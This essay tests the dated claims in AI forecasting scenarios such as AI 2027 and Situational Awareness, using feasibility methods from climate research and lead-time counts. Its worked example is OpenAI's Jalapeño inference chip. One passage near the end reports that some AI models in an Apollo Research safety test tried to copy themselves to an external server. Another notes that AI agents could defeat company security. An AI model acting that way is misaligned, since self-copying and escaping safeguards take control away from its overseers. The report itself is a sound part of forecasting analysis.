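Some critics test a scenario by multiplying probabilities. Future Scouting reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, gave each of eight conditions for *AI 2027* a 5% chance, which puts the chance of all eight at 0.0000000039%.

That calculation treats the conditions as independent, and many of them aren't. If an American company builds a superhuman coder, Chinese spies have more reason to steal it and the White House to get involved. If each condition has a 5% chance at the outset but an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all eight happen is about 1%, which is low but hundreds of millions of times higher than Marcus's figure.

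In 2006, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published cross-impact balance analysis, a method for dealing with such links. Experts choose the main factors in a story and list a few possible states for each. They then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or discourages each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A story is consistent if, for every factor, its state in the story has a total score at least as high as any alternative.

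Take a story in which the United States and China are racing, China is hurrying to build its own chip factories, and Washington lets American companies sell China advanced chips freely. The scores for the export policy might be:

| Influence | Open exports | Closed exports |
|---|---|---|
| The countries are racing | −2 | +2 |
| China is hurrying to build its own factories | +1 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

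The AI race gives Washington a reason to keep chips from China, while China's own factories make a ban less useful. Closed exports get the higher total score, so the story contradicts itself by leaving them open. The writer can change the story to close exports or explain why Washington would act against the pressure. The analyst then checks the other factors the same way. A computer can test every combination, which matters because ten factors with three states each give 59,049 possible stories.

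Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied the method in 2012 to storylines that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used for its emissions scenarios. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set had too few futures with very carbon-intensive growth.

The scores are still opinions, and real governments can be inconsistent. The table above would have ruled out Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China. The method also leaves out time, so a perfectly consistent story can still have impossible dates.

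### How climate researchers test their scenarios

Climate research has the closest working precedent for testing AI scenarios. The IPCC relies on hundreds of scenarios from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use. These models typically find the cheapest way to reach a climate goal, and the cheapest way may require something no country has ever done.

In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) distinguish plausible, feasible and probable events using the example of Anna, who might cross a lake. Her crossing is plausible if she gets a boat and learns to sail, feasible if she already has the boat and is learning, and probable if she can sail it and needs something from the other shore. They define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions", so a consistent story can be plausible without being feasible. Checking a scenario against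 lead times tests whether it is feasible in this sense.

IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, describes a widely used framework for such tests, which Elina Brutschin and colleagues developed in 2021. The IPCC used it in its Sixth Assessment Report. The framework covers five dimensions: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. It measures about two dozen indicators for each decade of a scenario and compares them with two thresholds. Some examples:

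| Dimension | Change within a decade | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | Energy from biomass, in exajoules (the world uses about 600 a year in all) | 300 | 600 |
| Economic | Coal power capacity that closes early | 20% | 50% |
| Economic | Loss of economic output compared with no climate policy | 5% | 10% |
| Technological | Increase in wind's share of electricity, in percentage points | 10 | 20 |
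| Technological | Increase in nuclear power's share, in percentage points | 5 | 10 |
| Socio-cultural | Fall in energy demand | 10% | 20% |

The institutional dimension has one indicator, which compares how fast a region cuts its emissions per person with how well it is governed. A cut of more than 20% in a decade counts as a high concern if the region's governance score is below 0.6 out of 1.

In IIASA's scale, concern is low when the literature already documents the change, medium when one could plausibly extrapolate the change from current knowledge, and high when the rate is unprecedented and speculative. These levels resemble *fits*, *tight* and *breaks*, but a claim is *tight* only if somebody has already achieved the speed it needs.

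The thresholds come from historical data where possible and otherwise from analogies. For example, the limits on economic losses are based on what governments spent during the Covid pandemic. Nuclear power has stricter limits than wind because its large units are slower to multiply. The same distinction may apply to AI, where chipmakers added packaging lines much faster than whole fabs.

The framework's first test covered the scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. Most stayed within geophysical limits, and technology raised no major concerns. Institutional concerns stood out because many scenarios had countries cutting emissions faster than their governments seemed able to manage. These concerns were modest in rich countries but severe around mid-century in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and the group of countries that includes Russia. Waiting ten years to act raised the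 overall level of concern.

Social change also seemed to cause few problems, but the evidence for this is weaker because few scenarios relied on large changes in behaviour and only 64 reported at least five of the seven indicators.

The framework combines the scores with a geometric mean, which suits dated stories poorly because it can almost hide a severe problem. If low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, a scenario with one high concern and four low ones scores about 1.25. In a chain of steps, one impossible step delays everything after it, so a tester should look at the worst score on the critical path instead of the average.

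### Building the limits into the model

Scoring a finished scenario shows where its assumptions are unrealistic, but not what would happen at a realistic speed. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, built the limits into eight climate models and reran them.

They restricted how fast countries could build wind, solar, nuclear and gas plants and carbon-capture equipment. They also capped each region's carbon price (the charge for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide) and how fast its emissions could fall. The caps depended on how effective the region's government was and loosened as governments improved.

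The most ambitious scenarios had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C without these limits. Adding the institutional limits lowered the best chance to between 5 and 45%, depending on the model and its assumptions.

Bertram and colleagues also measured how the limits affected each other. They set a looser goal, a better than 66% chance of staying below 2 °C, and compared the 2050 carbon price in the countries with the most effective governments with the price on the cheapest path:

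| Limits in the model | Carbon price, compared with the cheapest path |
|---|---|
| Technology only | Less than 2 times, in most models |
| Institutions only | 2 to 3 times, in most models |
| Technology and institutions | 3 to 4 times, in most models |
| Both, with lower energy demand and faster electrification | About 2 times |

The limits on building wind and solar plants look fairly harmless by themselves, but they matter more when weaker governments move slowly, because stronger ones then have to cut emissions faster.

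Checking dated claims one at a time can miss competition for the same resources. In *AI 2027*, datacenters, power plants, new fabs and, later, robot factories all need electricians and transformers. Each project might be possible if it had priority, but they can't all have priority in the same year.

### When the past is a poor guide

The main objection to all these tests is that past rates may not limit the future. Climate researchers have already made the mistake of assuming they do. Bertram and colleagues point out that prominent earlier studies concluded the world could stay below 2 °C only if all countries cooperated fully from 2010. That cooperation did not happen, but clean technology improved much faster than expected, and the goal is still reachable in the models with manageable effort.

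Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt faster than typical build times suggested, and METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in late 2026 was far higher than most forecasters had expected. Someone testing scenarios in 2024 who treated the records of the time as fixed limits would have ruled out too much.

Institutions have been less surprising than technology. Global emissions rose between 2020 and 2023 even as clean technology beat its forecasts, and in Bertram and colleagues' models institutions limit progress more than technology does. It therefore seems reasonable to rely less on an old record for a fast-growing industry than for a rulemaking or a treaty. But governments sometimes move very quickly, as the United States did when it rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, so the fastest precedent matters for them too.

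Jewell and Cherp recommend mapping many past cases by what they achieved and under what conditions, then placing the proposed change on the same map, which they call a feasibility space. For datacenters, one could plot each site's power against its build time and note whether it had its own generators. A claim near the edge of the cluster, among sites with similar advantages, is easier to believe than one far outside it, which needs a special explanation. This comparison would show more than a single record like Colossus, which was built in an existing empty factory.

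Past cases also include some of the politics that models leave out. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* describes a research project that uses historical data on new technologies to detect political and social limits. In GAO's review, the average federal rule took four years, which already includes the time agencies spent dealing with objections, so a tester should not add more time for ordinary opposition.

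Jewell and Cherp also ask who something is meant to be feasible for. They cite a 2014 analysis by Jesse Jenkins, who found that the highest carbon price American businesses and consumers would tolerate was about a hundredth of the estimated harm from emissions. Jenkins was writing to advise policymakers, so he treated resistance from businesses and consumers as a limit but left policymakers free to choose.

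*Plan A* is advice to governments, so a tester can assume that the president and Congress want the deal and ask whether they could carry it out in time. *AI 2027* is a forecast, so the tester also has to judge whether and when the president would choose to act, since the work can't start before then.

### AI scenarios so far

Neither *AI 2027*'s supplements nor its best-known critiques from 2025 and 2026 use backcasting, cross-impact balances or climate-style feasibility scores, though some use related methods. Denain and Rivière compared robot production with the fastest wartime industries, which is close to reference class forecasting. The LessWrong essay on Amdahl's law discusses which steps in AI research would stay slow, much as a critical path analysis would.

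According to Future Scouting's summary, the blogger titotal objected that the forecast's model assumed each doubling of AI's abilities would take 10% less time than the last, without justifying the figure or allowing for uncertainty about it. This objection affects the date of the superhuman coder, but not whether anyone could build the datacenters by then.

Future Scouting also advises forecasters to give probability distributions instead of precise timelines for highly uncertain developments. Distributions would describe the uncertainty better, but if a scenario only has China building a large AI datacenter around the end of the decade, nobody can work out when construction has to begin. *AI 2027* gives February 2027, which made it possible to find that the decision came several months too late.

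## A checking procedure, tried on one claim and on dates already past

The tools from planning, forecasting and climate research combine into a procedure that one person can apply to any dated scenario, using public sources and a spreadsheet:

1. Copy out every claim that has a date, together with its quantity. OpenBrain's 10 GW in December 2027 is ready to test, but a claim that the army adopts AI first needs a number of users or contracts. If the text has two figures for the same thing, as *AI 2027* does for the world's AI power in 2026, keep both.
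2. List what has to exist before the claim can be true, then what each of those things needs, until the list reaches things that already exist. Note which steps can overlap.
3. Find an ordinary duration and the fastest precedent for each step. Write down when the clock started in each case, and the date on which you looked the figure up.
4. Count back from the claimed date to a latest start date at both speeds, and compare it with the earliest date on which the story lets work begin.
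5. Look for evidence that somebody did begin by then, such as permits, satellite images, equipment orders, job adverts or company accounts.
6. Add up all the claims that draw on the same supply of wafers, turbines, electricians or investigators, and compare the total with what that supply can deliver. Count overlapping claims once. OpenBrain's new gigawatts in 2027, for instance, are part of the national total.
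7. Give each claim a verdict and a probability. Calculate the probability from the ranges in step 3, then lower it if people also have to choose to act.

The verdict covers only whether there is enough time, so a claim can *fit* and still be unlikely.

The record of past forecasts gives a rough starting point for the probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. So well-informed people making specific one-year forecasts about AI are right about half the time.

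### OpenBrain's inference chips

Dean forecasts that in the first quarter of 2027 the leading company will run its AI researchers mostly on chips it designed for inference, which means running a trained AI model. He expects it to have about 4,000 of these chips at first and 10,000 by the last quarter. Each chip would have as much silicon as 60 H100s, with 360 stacks of high-bandwidth memory directly on top of the logic.

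It needs so much memory because a model reads through its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for every word or part of a word it produces. The rate at which memory delivers data, called bandwidth, therefore limits how many copies a company can run and how fast each one runs. Dean's 4,000 chips would have the bandwidth of 800,000 H100s, while the same computing budget spent on Nvidia's B200 chips would have the bandwidth of about 350,000. Without its own chips, OpenBrain would get less than half as much work out of its AI researchers, which would slow the takeoff but probably not stop it.

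Copying out the claim reveals two problems. Dean gives each memory stack 24 gigabytes, which makes 8.6 terabytes (TB) for 360 stacks, but he gives the whole chip 17.8 TB. He also expects AI companies to automate chip design during 2027, which is too late to help design a chip that is already running in the first quarter.

The verdict also depends on which company is in the lead. Google has run its own chips, called TPUs, since 2015, so the claim would already be true if Google were ahead. Dean uses OpenAI as his example, and OpenAI unveiled its first inference chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives its specifications:

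| | Dean's chip | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon, in H100-sized chips | 60 | about 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 720 TB a second | 15.4 TB a second |
| Memory | 17.8 TB | 0.216 TB |
| First use | First quarter of 2027 | By the end of 2026 (planned) |

OpenAI links 128 Jalapeños in a rack, and together they have more bandwidth than two of Dean's chips. The scenario requires a total bandwidth, not a particular chip, so about 190,000 Jalapeños would be enough for early 2027. It makes sense to test three versions of the claim: that OpenAI has any inference chips of its own running by then, that it has enough to match Dean's total, and that it has the chip Dean describes.

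### Counting back to the start of the design

The most generous deadline is March 31, 2027, the end of the first quarter. Before then, OpenAI has to design the chip and send the final design to the factory, a step called tape-out. TSMC makes a few samples, and OpenAI tests them. TSMC then makes the wafers for the production run, packages the chips and ships them to datacenters. The table uses Epoch AI's manufacturing times, three months for installation and an assumed two months for testing.

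| Step | Time allowed | Must start by |
|---|---|---|
| Install the chips and get them running | 3 months | End of December 2026 |
| Package the production chips | 8 weeks before shipping | Early November 2026 |
| Make the production wafers | 16 weeks before shipping | September 10, 2026 |
| Test the samples | 2 months | July 10, 2026 |
| Tape-out, then make the samples | 16 weeks | March 20, 2026 |
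| Design at Jalapeño's pace | 9 months | June 2025 |
| Design at a more usual pace | 18 to 24 months | March to September 2024 |

A company that started its design when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 could have met the date with two months to spare at Jalapeño's pace, but would have missed it by at least seven months at the usual pace.

OpenAI had started work on a chip by October 2024, when Reuters reported that it was working with Broadcom, had hired engineers who built Google's TPUs, and had reserved capacity at TSMC for 2026. Anyone looking for evidence in April 2025 could have found that report.

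OpenAI says it took nine months to get from design to tape-out, and that its own AI models sped up the work. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) calls this ultra-fast. But the nine-month count starts late, because OpenAI had already been hiring and planning, and Broadcom had long experience of turning other companies' designs into chips. The lead time from the Reuters report to the planned first use is 26 months.

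According to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026), samples were already running at their target speed and power on June 24, 2026. If TSMC took the usual 16 weeks to make them, tape-out came by early March, about two weeks before the latest date in the table.

### Turning ranges into a probability

On June 24, OpenAI had about nine months left. The remaining steps might take this long, in months:

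| Remaining step | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish testing | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Make and package the production chips | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Install them | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose each duration is equally likely and the steps don't affect each other. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and 15 of them add up to nine months or less, so the chance of meeting the date is 56%.

OpenAI may also have ordered its production wafers before it finished testing, which is riskier but faster. In that case testing adds no delay, and the other two steps take at most nine months. The company's plan to begin using the chips by the end of 2026 suggests that it did this, because doing the three steps in sequence would meet that date only if each step took its shortest time.

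Testing can also reveal a flaw that the designers have to fix, which would take perhaps five months and rule out the March date in every combination. If the chance of such a flaw is one in four, OpenAI has a 42% chance of meeting the date with the steps in sequence and a 75% chance if it ordered early. If those two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 58%.

The one-in-four chance of a serious flaw is the weakest number here. In a 2024 survey by the software company Siemens, only 14% of chip projects needed no correction. If the samples had arrived on the same day but nobody had yet switched them on, 14% would be a better guess than 75% for the chance that the design had no serious flaws, and the answer would fall from 58% to 11%. Knowing that the samples worked changed the estimate far more than refining the lead times could have.

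The supply check in step 6 raises no major problem. Dean's 4,000 chips need about 8,600 wafers, roughly 5% of what TSMC's 3nm lines produce in a month. The 190,000 Jalapeños need as much memory as about 140,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year. But memory is scarce, so OpenAI needs to have ordered it well ahead.

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Probability |
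|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has its own inference chips running by March 31, 2027 | *Tight* | about 60% |
| It has enough to match Dean's 4,000 | *Tight* | about 30% |
| It has the chip Dean describes | *Breaks* | under 1% |

The 30% is a judgement. Companies usually make few units of a new chip in its first months, and 190,000 Jalapeños would draw about 130 MW, not counting cooling. The target for the end of 2027, about 470,000, is easier because OpenAI would have nine more months and plans to install gigawatts of Jalapeños.

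Dean's own chip fails because several of its parts would all have to be ready early. The main AI chips of 2026 have their memory beside the logic, where it is easier to cool. Dean's uses HBM4e, a memory generation that Nvidia had scheduled for the second half of 2027. The chip is also about as large as the biggest one on the market, which Cerebras makes from almost a whole wafer and without high-bandwidth memory.

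The lead times in the same table limit what AI-designed chips could do later in the story. Dean expects hardware that AI invents in mid to late 2027 to be in wide use in 2028. After tape-out, a chip takes about a year to reach datacenters. If AI started a design in July 2027 and finished it the same day, the first chips would be running in July 2028. If the design took nine months, as Jalapeño's did, they would be running in April 2029.

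### How *AI 2027* has been doing

A procedure like this should be tried on dates that have already passed. The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* twice on pace. A prediction that came true on schedule scores 1, and one moving half as fast as predicted scores 0.5.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. Some of the individual results:

| Prediction | Outcome |
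|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| OpenAI earning $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies within 0 to 2 months of each other |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

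The 65% depends on how one averages. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, and they did well. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the 65% because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much of it there will be. That is sensible for dating a takeoff, but the 65% gives less weight to the lead-time claims, which were among the scenario's most accurate.

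One grade changed because of an error in a published graph. METR measures the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace that the forecasters' model required for a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve they had published. Keeping both figures, as step 1 recommends, would have revealed the mismatch earlier.

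The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and found a pace of 70 to 90%, using 75% for its forecasts. This does not show a speed-up from 65%, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025. It also left out DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data.

The grades for qualitative predictions were more mixed. The group considered the scenario's account of early 2026, which was about AI automating coding, very accurate. It called the mid-2026 prediction that China would merge its AI projects "more of a miss", since there was no sign of a merger. China was about seven months behind on a broad index of capabilities, close to the scenario's six. In the scenario, OpenBrain had protected its models against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the group thought that neither OpenAI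 nor Anthropic had reached that level, because current AI agents could still defeat their security.

Grades can also fall when the graders revise their estimates of the past. A post on the blog Second Thoughts expressed alarm at the 17% score for AI's speed-up of research. Kokotajlo replied there that the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, and that the speed-up had since grown at about the expected rate. He added that the leading companies' revenue had by then passed the scenario's figures. Lifland said that valuations, which the group had put at 44% of the predicted pace a few months before, were now about on trend.

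Scott Alexander called the scenario about an 80th-percentile fast one, so a pace of 65 or 75% is roughly what its writers should have expected. For a lead-time check, the more useful question is which particular claims went wrong and whether anyone could have known:

| What went wrong | Would the procedure have found it? |
|---|---|
| AI scored lower on the software test | No |
| Rival companies stayed close together | No |
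| China did not merge its AI projects | No, though it flags the datacenter that was meant to follow |
| Real companies' security lagged behind OpenBrain's | Perhaps, if the checker had included the time to hire staff and rebuild systems |
| Wafers for AI chips ran short in 2026 | Yes, at step 6, if the checker had kept 3nm and 5nm lines apart |
| One company reaching 6 GW in 2026 looks unlikely | Yes, as *tight* |

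So the procedure would have found a minority of the errors so far. It should find more from 2027 on, because *AI 2027* places most of its unusual construction and staffing in 2027 and 2028, including the Tianwan datacenter, the security clearances and the robot factories.

Forecasters can also be too cautious, and lead times don't help there either. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits AI predictions made in mid-January of that year. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too conservative. Another prediction was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. A few months later, AI was proving so many obscure theorems that this seemed wrong too, although the author found on closer inspection that it was less clear. Lead times could not have exposed the first error, because the progress between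 January and March did not depend on a new factory or permit.

### Two years of *Situational Awareness*

Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) compares *Situational Awareness* with the evidence up to May 21, 2026, almost two years after Aschenbrenner published it. Dubach finds that the forecasts about technology and infrastructure mostly held up, while the political ones mostly failed or reversed.

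Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions were correct. He expected AI to improve by thinking for longer before it answers, and OpenAI released its first model of that kind, o1, within months. He also expected electricity to be scarce and datacenters to turn to natural gas. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion site, and Microsoft joined the oil company Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 in a 5 GW project in West Texas.

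On the political side, Aschenbrenner expected the leading AI companies to join a government project by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies behind it. By May 2026 there had been no merger, no such money and no coalition. He also expected the United States to tighten its export controls, but it allowed H200 sales to China and approved large chip shipments to the Gulf. Dubach calls the verdict on these predictions provisional because several of their deadlines have not passed.

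Two of the infrastructure successes look weaker next to the lead times. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with seeing that power would hold back AI more than chips would, but TSMC's management said in early 2026 that wafers were the main bottleneck. Dubach also counts the six-year wait for large gas turbines as support for the forecast that power would be scarce. But that wait is also one of the main reasons a 100 GW cluster is unlikely by 2030, which undermines another of Aschenbrenner's claims. His most demanding forecasts, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, are for dates that have not yet arrived.

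Dubach's explanation is that a single dated story works well for steady processes, such as spending and power use, and badly for anything that depends on elections and coalitions. This seems right, although the climate research found institutions less surprising than technology. Both findings can be true because past cases are a good guide to how long a government takes to carry out a decision but a poor guide to what it will decide. Anyone could have estimated from earlier rules the five weeks the H200 rule took to come into force, but few people expected it to loosen the controls.

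The procedure would therefore have passed Aschenbrenner's government project. He allowed more than three years for the project, and the US government took control of the insurer AIG within days.

Two other retrospectives from 2026 openly relied on AI. In the first, from March, the AI model Claude did the analysis from web searches, Google's Gemini criticised it in two rounds, and a person supplied the instructions and framing. In the second, written at the two-year mark, Claude helped substantially with research and drafting, while a person directed the work and reviewed the sources. It rated three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade, but they were only three to six months behind the best models.

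These are useful for finding claims and sources, but their agreement with each other is weak evidence because both used the same AI model and much the same public reporting, and the second borrows figures from the first. The first gave little attention to the race with China, a central part of Aschenbrenner's argument, until a reader pointed this out. It is best to check any number at its source before using it.

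Dubach doesn't mention any AI help, but his essay needs the same care. He writes that every model in a December 2024 safety test by Apollo Research tried to copy itself to an external server, but Apollo saw this in only some of them. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusions about power or politics.

### False alarms, missed errors and hindsight

A check can fail by rejecting a date that somebody then meets. Colossus is the standard example, and Jalapeño could easily have been another. A checker in April 2025 might have assumed that OpenAI was only then starting, and allowed 18 months for the design and a year for the rest. That checker would have expected the first chips in about October 2027 and judged the claimed date more than six months too early.

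Using the fastest precedent would have prevented that mistake. Google's first TPU went from design to datacenters in 15 months in the 2010s, and at that speed a chip begun in April 2025 would be running by July 2026. The first TPU was a much simpler chip, but a checker who ignored the precedent for that reason would have reached the wrong answer.

For fast-growing industries such as datacenters and AI chips, a checker could shorten the fastest precedent by about a quarter before labeling a claim *breaks*. This would make the check somewhat less accurate, because a few impossible dates would pass as *tight*.

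How much that matters depends on who is using the result. If officials wrongly conclude that a Chinese datacenter cannot be ready before 2028, they may be unprepared when it opens. If they wrongly conclude that inspectors can reach every datacenter by the end of 2029, they may sign a treaty that nobody can enforce on time. The same claim may therefore deserve a looser test in a forecast, where false alarms are the greater worry, than in a plan, where missed errors are.

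The procedure mainly misses errors in claims about what AI can do and what governments will choose. It can't check a benchmark score. For a political decision, it can set an outer limit, such as the last month in which Congress could pass a law, but someone else has to judge whether Congress will.

Lead times are easiest to find after the event, but judgments made then are less reliable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. A checker who knows that Jalapeño took nine months will tend to compare Dean's chip with fast projects, and one who knows that a datacenter opened late will tend to think of slow ones. Finished projects also leave better records than abandoned ones, which makes past projects look faster overall than they were.

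Hindsight can also be unfair to a scenario's writers. In April 2025 nobody knew that GE Vernova's order book would reach 122 GW, or that nearly all the main AI chips would move to 3nm in the same year. Judging whether Dean or Aschenbrenner made a mistake should involve only what was public when they wrote, while judging whether the date can still be met should involve the latest figures. Several of the verdicts on *AI 2027* rest on data from late 2026, so they are better evidence about the dates than about its writers' skill.

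Checkers can publish their durations and probabilities before the date arrives and score them afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 58% for OpenAI's chip will score 0.18 if the chips are running on March 31, 2027, and 0.34 if they are not. One score is weak evidence, since a good forecaster will sometimes be unlucky, but thirty or forty would show whether a checker's 60% claims come true about 60% of the time.
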